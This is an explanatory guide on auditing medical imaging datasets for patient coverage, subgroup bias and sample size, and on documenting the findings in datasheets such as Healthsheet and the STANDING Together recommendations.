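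### Stating the target population

The team should first write down which patients the model is for, including their ages, country, care setting and reason for imaging. The description should be specific enough to compare with a dataset, such as "adults who come to a British emergency department short of breath" rather than "people who need a chest X-ray".

The American, British and Canadian medical device regulators also ask that datasets represent the intended patients, which is one of the principles they published in 2021 (Hill, 2024, *AI in imaging*).

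The target population is rarely the general population. People who have heart scans tend to be older than average, so a dataset with an average age of 70 may be about right for a model that reads those scans. *Machine learning for medical imaging* points out that people in a population study can differ from patients referred to a hospital, for example in how many have the disease. The test set has to match the target population, so a random sample of a dataset that doesn't match it is not a suitable test set.

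### Building the coverage table

The coverage table has a row for each group and columns for the number of patients, their share of the dataset and their share of the target population. Age, sex, race or ethnicity, country, care setting and, if the images show skin, skin tone each need their own rows, including one for missing values. The auditor should count patients rather than images, because some patients have far more images than others. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues found in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) that one patient in ChestX-ray14 has 184 images.

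Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, made such tables for six public datasets of heart ultrasound. Three of the six had information on race or ethnicity, in two cases only because the researchers added it. These are some of the results, as shares of patients:

| Dataset | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Other or not recorded |
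|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMED-2, Boston | 84.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| MIMIC-IV-ECHO, Boston | 65.8% | 16.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 11.1% |
| EchoNet-LVH, one Stanford group | 42.3% | 4.0% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 26.5% |
| EchoNet-LVH, one Los Angeles group | 53.3% | 18.3% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |

Missing values limit what an auditor can conclude from a table like this. In the Stanford group, 14.4% of patients are recorded as Asian, and 18.7% have no recorded race or ethnicity. Asian patients are therefore 17.8% of those with a known value, but their true share could be from 14.4% to 33.1%. If the target population is 20% Asian, an auditor can't tell whether the dataset has too few Asian patients or too many.

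An auditor can sometimes fill these gaps from better records. MIMIC-IV-ECHO has no demographic fields of its own, so Feeney and colleagues linked it to the same patients' hospital records. The hospital had recorded race at each admission, sometimes inconsistently, so the researchers used each patient's most frequent entry. For TMED-2, they checked the health records and found that the patients previously listed as "Other" were mostly Asian or had no recorded race. An "Other" category can therefore be an artefact of record-keeping, and results for it may not describe any real group.

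Missing values may also be concentrated in particular institutions. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* describes training data from several institutions, two of which supplied most of the images. Most patients from one of these two, and some from the other, had no sex or age in their file headers. Deleting every incomplete record would have removed most of the first institution's patients, and with them much of the information about its equipment and mix of diagnoses. It is better to keep such patients in the table as "not recorded", with counts for each hospital.

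The auditor then compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the target population. If people over 80 make up 12% of the intended patients but 3% of the dataset, their share of the dataset is a quarter of what it should be. This comparison shows which groups to examine more closely, but not whether a group is too small to test.

### Comparing diagnoses within each group

A group can be well represented overall but have hardly any healthy patients, or hardly any sick ones. The next table should therefore divide each group by diagnosis. TMED-2 has labels for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves:

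| Group | Scans | No stenosis | Early stenosis | Significant stenosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 93 | 138 | 274 |
| Black | 27 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| Asian | 43 | 15 | 17 | 11 |
| Latino | 17 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Not recorded | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

In the dataset, 18% of the scans of white patients show no stenosis, compared with 41% for Black patients and 47% for Latino patients. Anything in the image that correlates with race could therefore help a model predict the diagnosis. All seven scans with no recorded race have the same label, but seven scans are too few to show much.

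The auditor should also divide each group by hospital and scanner, because acquisition site can be a confounder. If most of the Black patients come from one hospital, a difference in model performance between Black and white patients may really be a difference between hospitals.

Treatment can differ between groups too. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) counted chest drains in two public datasets. In ChestX-ray14, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. A model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs would therefore find a larger share of them in men, even if the dataset had equal numbers of men and women. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common in men and women with a collapsed lung, but among patients without one, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so the same model would give more false alarms for men.

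Differences in how common a disease is can also distort comparisons between groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about a model that detects enlarged hearts, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.70. A model with that score could detect 45% of enlarged hearts and correctly identify 95% of normal ones. Its plain accuracy would be 90% in a group where 10% of patients have an enlarged heart and 75% in a group where 40% do, even though it recognises each kind of heart equally well in both groups. Auditors should compare groups by sensitivity and by specificity, which is the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears.

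### Counting positive cases

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of sick patients in the test set, whatever their share of the dataset. With p as the sensitivity and n as the number of positive cases, the simple formula from the label check gives this 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For a sensitivity of 0.90, 30 positive cases give a margin of error of about ±0.11, and 300 give about ±0.03. A margin of ±0.05 requires 139 positive cases.

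Percentages alone can mislead. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 patients is 20% Black, another of 100,000 is 2% Black, and 15% of the Black patients in each have the disease. The first dataset looks more diverse, but it has only 30 Black patients with the disease, while the second has 300. If a random fifth of the patients in each dataset go into a test set, the first test set will have about 6 Black patients with the disease and the second about 60.

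The simple formula works badly in small samples and when sensitivity is close to 0 or 1. If a model detects 27 of 30 cases, the formula gives a range of 0.79 to 1.01, even though sensitivity cannot exceed 1. The Wilson method gives 0.74 to 0.97. If the model detects all 10 of 10 cases, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, as if the sensitivity were certain, while the Wilson range is 0.72 to 1.00.

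Comparing two groups is even harder. With 30 positive cases in one group and 300 in the other, and a sensitivity of about 0.90 in both, the margin of error for the difference is about ±0.11. A real gap of five percentage points would probably go unnoticed. Adding more patients to the larger group would hardly reduce the margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller one.

Feeney and colleagues tested a published model on TMED-2's three official test sets, which contain five, four and four scans of Black patients. The model's balanced accuracy on those scans was 33%, 83% and 67%, and the confidence interval for the average ran from 0% to 100%. Even the results by sex were unstable. The model scored 89% for women and 60% for men on the first test set, but did slightly better for men on the second. These results don't show whether the model is fair.

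A team with too few positive cases in a group can use cross-validation or look for another dataset that includes more of that group. Merging groups also raises the number of cases, but it can hide differences between them. Feeney and colleagues cite earlier work finding that broad racial categories may understate disparities that finer ones reveal. One compromise is to publish counts for the finer categories but test performance only on those with enough positive cases.

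### Coverage in abdominal CT datasets

*State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 public datasets of abdominal CT scans, with the last search in January 2026. The datasets contain 47,049 scans, but many are reused from older collections. The abstract gives the reused share as 51%, while the review's count of 23,746 original scans implies 49.5%. Adding up the patients in several of these datasets would therefore count many people more than once.

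North America and Europe accounted for 75.3% of the datasets. This percentage counts datasets rather than patients, so a collection of 20 scans counts as much as one with thousands. The reviewers found no datasets from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or most of the Middle East.

The reviewers use liver cancer to explain why patient coverage matters. In Western patients, it usually develops in a liver already scarred by hepatitis C, alcohol or metabolic disease. In sub-Saharan Africa and parts of East Asia, it often develops in an unscarred liver after hepatitis B or exposure to aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. These patients are younger, and the disease looks different on their scans. A model trained only on Western patients might miss the disease in this group, although the reviewers did not test this.

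Three reviewers separately rated the risk of seven kinds of bias as low, moderate or high in each of the 22 datasets with at least 100 public scans, using only published documents. A fourth reviewer settled disagreements with a radiologist's help. The reviewers rated 16 of the 22 datasets at high risk of racial bias. A dataset could get this rating for containing a single racial group or for coming from a single hospital in a racially uniform area, so the figure is partly based on judgements about location rather than counts of patients by race.

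The overall score for each dataset is:

score = number of high ratings + (number of moderate ratings + number of missing ratings) / 3

A score of 3 or more means "critical" bias, 2 to just under 3 means "high", 1 to just under 2 means "moderate", and anything lower means "low". If the documents did not have enough information to rate a category, the reviewers treated it as a moderate risk. This is stricter than ignoring the gap, but it can still give poorly documented datasets a better score. A dataset with no information on any of the seven categories would score 2.33, while one that described three serious problems would score at least 3. Missing information was common, and the reviewers could not rate the balance of age and sex for six of the 22 datasets.

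Some of the published classifications don't follow the rule. WAW-TACE and WORC-GIST each have three high ratings, which is enough for "critical", but the review classifies them as "high". Applying the rule to all 22 datasets would move five into a worse class. The text also says that no dataset had a low risk of selection bias, but the table gives three that rating. It is safer to use the individual ratings and treat the overall classes as rough.

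The three reviewers agreed reasonably well overall before they settled their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.84). It ranged from 0.82 for selection bias, which concerns the variety of patients without the disease, to only 0.20 for temporal bias, which concerns the dates of collection.

Even a dataset with the best rating isn't suitable for every purpose. One of the three datasets in that class contains only children, from five days to 16 years old, so it covers none of the patients a model for adults is meant for.

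### Coverage in skin and eye datasets

Early reviews found that most public datasets of skin and eye images had too little information to assess coverage. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 94 openly available eye datasets with 507,724 images. Of these datasets, 74% included no information about patients' age, sex or ethnicity, even in aggregate. Only one dataset came from sub-Saharan Africa.

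In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) examined 106,950 images from 21 open datasets. Age and sex were available for more than three-quarters of the images, but ethnicity for only 1.3% and skin type for 2.1%. Skin type was recorded on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very pale skin that always burns in the sun) to VI (the darkest skin). Including datasets that gave only totals, skin type was known for 2,436 images, of which ten showed type V and one showed type VI.

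Later reviews show only modest improvement. In *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (2024), Alipour, Burke and Courtney found skin types recorded in three of 54 datasets. The largest, Fitzpatrick17k, has 635 images of type VI, which is far more than before but still fewer than six on average for each of its 114 diagnoses. In *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues found skin tone labels in three of 35 datasets. Their search ended in November 2024, so newer datasets may have better records.

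Those counts don't show a precise trend, because Wen and colleagues counted images and the later reviews counted datasets, from different lists. Sollis and colleagues also say that more than 70% of the datasets came from light-skinned populations, but they based this on the contributors' locations (North America, Europe or Oceania), which are a poor substitute for recorded skin tone.

Dataset makers can record this information when they plan for it. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* describes a collection with each patient's sex, approximate age and skin tone, and the region. Some skin type details are in a file attached to the paper and not in the archive download, so an auditor has to check both.

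Datasets from before 2020 still matter because they were the main benchmarks in nearly all studies of AI in dermatology from 2020 to 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*. Even when the images are diverse, studies often don't break down their results. Sollis and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies in which at least 10% of the training data showed darker skin, and none of the studies gave results by skin type.

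### How coverage affects performance

An experiment on chest X-rays provides the clearest evidence that the mix of patients can matter. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ChestX-ray14 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images from women. They kept the total number of images the same, used the same number of images of each disease for men and women, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

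Networks trained only on men had lower AUCs for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, average results for that sex were significantly worse than with an equal mix. Networks trained on an equal mix did about as well for each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The researchers saw the same tendency in CheXpert and with two other kinds of network.

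Weng and colleagues repeated the test with one image per patient, so that people with dozens of X-rays would not dominate. The share of women in the training set still affected the results for some diseases, but it did not explain all the differences. Networks were better at recognising collapsed lungs in men in ChestX-ray14, even when all the training images came from women, but better at recognising them in women in CheXpert, regardless of the share of women in the training set.

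A biological difference between men and women should produce a similar gap in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. To test whether the gap arises because breast tissue hides part of the lungs, Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on the ChestX-ray14 test images, regardless of the training data, which suggests that those images or their labels are responsible. One possible cause is the uneven use of chest drains, which would favour men in ChestX-ray14 but could cause more false alarms for men in CheXpert.

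The evidence on underdiagnosis, in which a model calls a sick patient healthy, has a similar weakness. According to Weng and colleagues, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed women and non-white patients more often than others. Critics replied that the groups also differed in age and in the diseases they had, and that biased labels could affect both the training and the test data. The gaps alone therefore can't establish whether the mix of patients in the training data, the patients' condition or the labels caused them, although these objections don't show that the models were fair.

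Rafferty and Rajan also found that a chest X-ray model performed better for men than for women on three public datasets, and worse for younger and older patients than for others. The groups with worse results were also smaller in the training data. But the researchers did not vary the mix of patients, so their result is weaker evidence that the mix caused these differences than experiments that did vary it.

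In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when the mix of patients matters. They took models already trained on a random sample of a dataset and trained each one further on 11 versions of the data, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of older patients did not affect how well the model detected fluid around the lungs in those patients. On HAM10000, the skin dataset, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included no images from that source.

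Alloula and colleagues checked whether the groups that benefited most were the rarest, the ones with the worst results, or the ones with an uneven mix of diagnoses. None of these explanations held consistently. They propose instead that a group's share of the data matters more when the model's embeddings separate that group from the others.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between two groups in the probability of falling in any region of the embedding space. Calculating it separately for sick and healthy patients limits how much a classifier's sensitivity and specificity can differ between the groups. Suppose the distance between men and women is 0.02 among both sick and healthy patients. Any classifier that uses those embeddings labels every image in some region positive, so its sensitivity and specificity can each differ by at most two percentage points between men and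 women, regardless of the mix of data used to train it.

This guarantee applies only when the embeddings stay fixed and the team retrains just the last layer. The experiments also provide little evidence about training without a group from the start. Even the models with a 0% share in further training had probably been trained on members of the group earlier, because their initial training used a random sample.

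Labelling errors can create a performance gap between groups of any size. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes models that classify breast density in mammograms, with images grouped by the machine's manufacturer. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some images from the largest group. The model detected 89.8% of the positive cases in that group when they chose its cut-off using correct labels, but only 51.8% when they used the biased labels. Adding more patients with the same labelling problem would not have fixed this.

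Balancing the training data is worth trying, but a team should measure whether it helped. If the only way to achieve balance is to remove patients from the larger group, the loss of data may outweigh the benefit. Either way, the test set needs enough patients from each group to show whether the training mix mattered.

### Estimating missing race or skin tone from images

When a dataset has no record of race or skin tone, a team can ask people or a program to estimate it from the images. The main argument for doing this is that auditors often can't check for gaps otherwise. Wen and colleagues found ethnicity recorded for only 1.3% of skin images. Rough estimates can also show that a dataset has almost no dark skin, even if some estimates are wrong.

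The main argument against it is that it can be wrong. The Fitzpatrick scale depends on how skin reacts to the sun, which a photograph doesn't show. *Artificial Intelligence Predicts Fitzpatrick Skin Type, Pigmentation, Redness, and Wrinkle Severity* describes a model trained on labels that one dermatologist assigned from photographs. Such a model can learn to match the dermatologist's estimates, but matching them doesn't show that they were right.

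A common alternative is the individual typology angle (ITA), which a program calculates from the colour of the skin:

ITA = arctan[ (L − 50) / b ] × 180 / π

L is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b measures how yellow the skin looks. Skin with L = 70 and b = 15 has an angle of 53°, which usually counts as light. If the same skin is in shade and L falls to 60, the angle is 34°, which counts as intermediate. *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions* examines this method on photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions, as many public images are.

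Agreement figures can make automated skin-type estimates look more accurate than they are. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, a program's estimate was within one Fitzpatrick type of a dermatologist's for 90.7% of images, but matched exactly for only 45.7%. With the six types combined into three groups, Cohen's kappa was 0.22. Most of the images showed light skin, which makes chance agreement high. The program also tended to rate skin as darker than the dermatologist did.

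These errors can hide a real gap in performance when few patients have dark skin. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of skin cancer, 40 of them on dark skin. The model being tested detects 90% of cancers on light skin and 60% on dark skin. A program that estimates skin tone labels 90% of the dark-skin images as dark, but also 5% of the light-skin ones. The group it labels dark then has 36 dark-skin images and 48 light-skin ones. Measured sensitivity in that group is 77%, so the 30-point gap looks like about 13 points.

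Estimating race is even harder to justify. Race and ethnicity are categories that people or hospitals assign, and Alipour and colleagues point out that people of one ethnicity can have many skin types. A program that predicts race from X-rays may also have learned which hospital an image came from. And some patients would object to a stranger assigning them a race.

Estimates of patients' personal characteristics seem reasonable for deciding whether a dataset needs a closer look, if the auditor checks a sample against recorded values and keeps the estimates in a separate column. They should not fill gaps in the coverage table, where readers would mistake them for patients' own answers. The team should also check that the dataset's terms of use allow such estimates.

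A team can also look for kinds of images on which a model performs poorly, without assigning anyone to a demographic group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* used embeddings from a general-purpose model to sort chest X-rays into clusters of similar images, then compared performance across the clusters. This may reveal a problem that the recorded fields miss, but someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

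### Publishing patient details safely

Age, ethnicity, hospital and diagnosis can together identify a person even when none of them does so alone. If a dataset has only one patient with type VI skin and a rare cancer, someone who knows that patient may recognise the record and learn everything else in it.

Removing identifying details protects patients but can reduce coverage. Wen and colleagues note that dataset makers may exclude photographs of faces or recognisable tattoos, which leaves out some patients and some parts of the body. Hill's list of risks for medical AI, taken from a standard on risk management, includes "bias due to privacy".

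Dataset makers can publish totals and restrict access to individual records. Feeney and colleagues obtained sex, race and ethnicity for TMED-2 with ethical approval, then published counts for each group. Dataset makers can also replace exact ages with bands and hide very small counts, but they must check that nobody can recover those counts by subtraction. If the TMED-2 table had hidden the count of seven scans with significant stenosis from Latino patients, a reader could have recovered it by subtracting the other two counts, 8 and 2, from the total of 17.

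The terms of release matter because a public file is practically impossible to recall. *A Clinician's Guide to Sharing Data for AI in Ophthalmology* describes a range of terms, the most open of which lets anyone reuse the data without restriction. Detailed demographic fields are safer in a separate file that researchers can get only by signing an agreement. Unless the public page lists this file, an auditor will reasonably assume nobody collected the information.

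## Recording the findings in datasheets and meeting outside requirements

At the end of an audit, the team records what it checked, found and decided, usually in a datasheet, which answers a set list of questions about the dataset. This record saves the next team from repeating the work, and some regulators and journals now expect much of the same information.

### The original datasheet proposal

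The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply components with a datasheet giving their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for machine learning datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which contains about 50 questions in seven groups. The table paraphrases one question from each group and adds the audit results that would fit there.

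| Group | Example of a question | Audit results that fit here |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset, and who paid for it? | The original source, if the auditor found it |
| Composition | Are there any errors, sources of noise or redundancies? | Duplicates, wrong labels and missing patient groups |
| Collection process | How and when did the creators acquire the data? | Hospitals, scanners and dates for each diagnosis |
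| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | Differences in cropping or file conversion between classes |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | The decision to use, repair, restrict or reject it |
| Distribution | Which licence and terms of use apply? | The terms of each source dataset |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of known errors? | Faults that researchers found after the release |

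Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. A hospital that reads the question about equipment before deleting the file headers can record the scanner for every image instead of having to report that the information is gone.

The researchers revised the questions for about a year, testing them on a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews. Product teams at two American technology companies also tried the questions. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones when these had their own section, so the researchers moved those questions into the other sections. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. On lawyers' advice, they replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, so that nobody had to make a legal judgement to fill in the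 form.

"Datasheets for Datasets" advises against generating datasheets automatically, because one purpose of writing them is to make dataset creators think about their choices. It still seems sensible to let a program count the images and patients, since people make mistakes when they enter these numbers by hand. But a program can't explain, for example, why a clinic left out patients who needed an interpreter.

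An auditor who did not make the dataset will be unable to answer many of the datasheet's questions. "Unknown" is then a useful answer, especially if the auditor adds where they looked and whether they asked the creators.

### Healthsheet

The original datasheet questions leave out some information that matters for medical data. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) therefore adapted them in *Healthsheet* after interviewing 21 experts, including clinicians, lawyers and machine-learning researchers. The interviewees complained most often about unclear or scattered information, followed by subjective labels and unclear rules about which patients a dataset includes. One pointed out that a dataset could define a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, and that the choice can leave out women and ethnic minorities.

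Several of the new questions match checks in an audit:

- **Equipment and sites.** Were healthy patients recorded on one device and sick patients on another? Did the women come from one site and the men from another?
- **Labels.** What share of the labels comes from the best available evidence, such as a biopsy? How many people labelled each item, how well did they agree, and does the dataset include every answer or only the majority's?
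- **Patient groups.** Did patients describe their own ethnicity, or did a member of staff or a database supply it?
- **Versions.** What changed since the last version? Does the new one add patients, or only more data from the same patients?

The question about devices is particularly useful because a curator can often answer it with a simple table, while an outside auditor may have to infer the answer from image sizes and texture.

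The interviewees disagreed about whether a datasheet should describe the researchers who made the dataset. Most liked a question about the demographics of the research team, but one argued that this information explains why a dataset exists and does little to help people interpret it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues kept a version of the question and added one about the team's expertise.

The researchers then tried to complete Healthsheets for three public datasets, one of hospital records and two about multiple sclerosis. None is an imaging dataset. Information about how the data were acquired was among the hardest to find, and even for MIMIC-III, the best documented of the three, they could not find it for every field. They had to search official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. They recommend that a dataset's owners confirm what outsiders write about it.

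All the interviewees said they would use a Healthsheet if a dataset came with one, but this is weak evidence of what they would do, because they were talking to the people developing it. The interviews are more useful for understanding why so few datasheets exist. *Datasheets for Datasets* had 574 citations by then, but few of the researchers who cited it had made a datasheet. Interviewees said that creators get little credit for the work, and one imagined a creator with an odd dataset who would "want to hide that a bit or bury it". *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that intended uses were documented best and collection and processing worst, which fits this explanation.

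### A completed datasheet for chest X-rays

The datasheet for CheXpert, the Stanford chest X-ray dataset, contains both good and bad answers. Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021) answered the original datasheet questions in *Structured dataset documentation*, two years after the dataset's release.

One of their best answers concerns the number of images per patient. These are the figures for the training set, with some rows combined:

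| Images per patient | Patients | Share of patients | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,581 | 35.0% | 10.1% |
| 2 to 5 | 32,107 | 49.7% | 40.0% |
| 6 to 10 | 6,330 | 9.8% | 21.1% |
| 11 to 30 | 3,207 | 5.0% | 22.8% |
| More than 30 | 315 | 0.5% | 6.1% |

This table shows that about 15% of the patients account for half of the images. The dataset therefore needs a patient-level split, and its 223,414 images provide much less independent evidence than the same number of images from different patients would. Garbin and colleagues warn that the patients with many images may reduce the effective size of the dataset.

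Their answer to another question is much less helpful. The question is whether any information is missing from individual records.

**The published answer:** "All instances are complete."

A more usable answer would be "We have no record of which X-ray machine made each image. For pneumonia, 195,806 of the 223,414 training images (87.6%) have an empty label because the report did not mention the disease. An empty label does not mean a radiologist ruled pneumonia out."

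All the facts in the longer answer come from other parts of the same datasheet. The short answer may mean only that every record has an image and a row in the label file. But a reader who saw only the short answer would not learn that they can't test whether the X-ray machine predicts the diagnosis.

Other answers have similar problems. The answer to the question about sensitive data is "No", although the question gives health data as an example and every record contains a chest X-ray and diagnostic labels. The answer about errors and redundancies discusses only labels, so a reader can't tell whether anyone searched for duplicate images. The age table lists three infants and nobody between 2 and 12. These may be real infants, but an age of 0 can also stand for a missing value, so an auditor should look at those images.

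A datasheet can also go out of date. Garbin and colleagues wrote in their 2021 datasheet that the raw images and the radiology reports would stay private and that there were no plans to update the dataset. *CheXpert Plus* (2024) then released the reports, more details about the patients, and the images in DICOM format with 47 header fields each. Someone relying on the 2021 datasheet would wrongly conclude that they can't compare the labels with the reports. Every datasheet therefore needs a date and the version of the dataset it describes.

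### Recording a known fault without changing the dataset

Results on a corrected version of a popular dataset are no longer comparable with earlier ones. The ISIC 2020 melanoma dataset offers a good compromise. It has 33,126 skin images from 2,056 patients and was the training data for a public competition. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) reports that a clerical error put 425 pixel-identical duplicates into the dataset.

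The duplicates remain in the public dataset so that it still matches the one the competitors used. A file on the dataset's official page lists their identifiers. A team comparing its model with the competition entries can train on all the images, and a team starting a new study can use the list to remove the extra copies. If 425 is the number of surplus copies, removing them leaves 32,701 images.

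Doing both and reporting both results is better still. The duplicates are only 1.3% of the images, but the dataset has just 584 melanomas, so a few repeated melanomas could disproportionately affect a small test set.

Other dataset makers can do the same. A useful notice lists each affected image, what is wrong with it, how the makers found the problem, and the date and version. The detection method matters because a team with a list of pixel-identical copies, such as ISIC's, still has to search for near-duplicates.

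The notice also has to reach people who download copies. The competition distributed the dataset through Kaggle, but Rotemberg and colleagues promised to announce any changes on the official page in the ISIC Archive.

Leaving a fault in place makes less sense when users can't avoid it by excluding a few images. If all the cancers came from one scanner and all the healthy patients from another, a list of the affected images would include the whole dataset. The notice should then warn people not to use the data for diagnosis. If the labels are wrong, the makers can publish corrected ones in a separate file and keep the old ones for comparison.

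The ISIC paper also describes steps that an auditor could not work out from the images. For example, when benign moles had been photographed on several dates, the makers chose images so that the dates would be similar for patients with and without melanoma. They did this to reduce differences in lighting and cameras between the groups. They disclose that nobody recorded the cameras, so a later user can't check directly whether it worked.

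### Adding test results to the description

The main objection to datasheets is that describing data doesn't test it. A curator can answer every question honestly and still not know that a third of the images are duplicates. Gebru and colleagues accept this, writing that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains. *BDNeuro-MRI* illustrates the danger, since it is described as "leakage-free" but overlaps with a Kaggle dataset.

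The best reply is that test results can be part of the record, as they are in electronics. Each entry should give the method, the threshold, the number of images or patients examined, the result and the decision. This is what it might look like for an invented dataset of 12,000 chest X-rays from 4,000 patients:

| Check | Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Compared checksums with version 1.2 of the original release | 11,940 files match and 60 have no known source | Removed the 60 files |
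| Duplicates | Correlation of at least 0.98, with 100 pairs inspected on each side of the threshold | 180 pairs | Kept each pair on one side of the split |
| Patients | Compared patient numbers across the training, validation and test sets | No overlap | Kept the split |
| Acquisition | Trained a classifier on width and height, with 20 patient-level splits | Average AUC of 0.57, against a limit of 0.60 set in advance | Used the data and reported the score |
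| Labels | Two readers and a senior reader checked 457 random images | 23 wrong labels (5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.4% to 7.4%) | Paid readers to check the whole test set |
| Coverage | Counted patients by age, sex and ethnicity | No ethnicity for 2,800 patients, and only 12 test patients over 80 with the disease | Made no claims about ethnic groups or patients over 80 |
| Other datasets | Not done | Unknown | Warned users to search for overlap before external testing |

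The last row is as important as the others because a blank space could mean either that the team found no duplicates or that it did not look for them. The team should also publish its code and the lists of affected images where the terms of use allow it, so that others can repeat the checks.

A team can still choose a lenient threshold or leave out a test that its dataset failed, and readers can't detect the omission. Writing down the planned tests and thresholds beforehand helps, as does an audit by people who did not make the dataset.

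### Whether datasheets change what people do

The most direct evidence comes from Karen Boyd's research. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Boyd asked whether tools such as datasheets would help engineers find and address ethical concerns in training data. In *Datasheets for datasets help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data* (2021), Boyd gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, which they consulted, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

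This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the experiment was about ethical problems. Engineers who notice that a dataset might invade people's privacy may not notice that image width predicts cancer. They might also mention a problem and then train the model anyway. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a medical image dataset that has a known shortcut, and to count how many teams change their plans.

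Writing a datasheet may help more than reading one, because the writer has to look at the data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies had used to train language models. When two researchers wrote a datasheet for it years after its release, they found several thousand duplicated books. But a datasheet's questions don't guarantee that anyone will investigate. The CheXpert datasheet's answer to the question about redundancies doesn't mention any search for duplicates.

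### The STANDING Together recommendations

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. Of these, 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them.

The researchers drafted 30 items based on a review of existing standards and a survey. They then used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds, with revisions between rounds.

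| Stage | People who voted | Items | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, September to October 2022 | 194 | 30 | None removed |
| Online, November to December 2022 | 106 | 30, revised | None removed |
| Online, April to May 2023 | 71 | 1 new item | Kept |
| Meeting in Birmingham, June 2023 | 26 | 31, plus 1 added at the meeting | 3 removed, 29 left |

The 26 people at the meeting chose the final 29 items, so it would be misleading to say that 194 experts agreed on them. Nearly half of the 194 did not vote in the next round. The online rounds were also unlikely to remove anything, because an item dropped out only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. The meeting's rule was stricter, since an item needed at least 70% of the votes to stay.

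The voters came from 25 countries and included data scientists, health professionals, regulators and members of the public. Alderman and colleagues also give a figure of 58 countries, but that includes people who only read a draft on the project's website. They acknowledge that using English and online surveys excluded some people.

#### For people who document datasets

Some of the 18 items, such as a plain-language summary and a permanent identifier, are easy to meet. The harder ones require the curator to explain how the dataset came to be unbalanced or incomplete.

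The curator should report how much data is missing, the likely causes and any differences between groups. If 5% of white patients and 30% of Black patients have no follow-up scan, for example, an overall figure of 8% alone would hide the difference. The curator should then say whether the difference might be due to travel costs, referral practices or something else.

Another demanding item is to explain how the equipment or processing could introduce bias. Alderman and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. For images, they suggest using DICOM fields to record the device and software where possible. But curators often delete most of the DICOM header to protect privacy, so they may have to publish only a summary of the devices used for each diagnosis.

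The curator should also identify groups at risk of worse health because of social conditions, and provide data on the relevant characteristics. These vary by country (caste, for example, matters only in some), so the project gives no fixed list. If publishing a characteristic could identify or endanger someone, the curator should give only totals.

The documentation for a dataset collection should explain how the curator chose each source dataset and combined the datasets' categories. This would help an auditor trace duplicates, but none of the 29 items specifically calls for a duplicate search, so a curator could follow all 18 documentation items without running one. Alderman and colleagues recommend using Healthsheet and the original datasheet questions as well, because those cover more than bias.

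#### For people who use datasets

The item that most affects users of public data is that every dataset used to develop a health technology should have documentation that meets the first 18 recommendations. If the original makers did not provide it, the developer using the dataset should say so and explain why.

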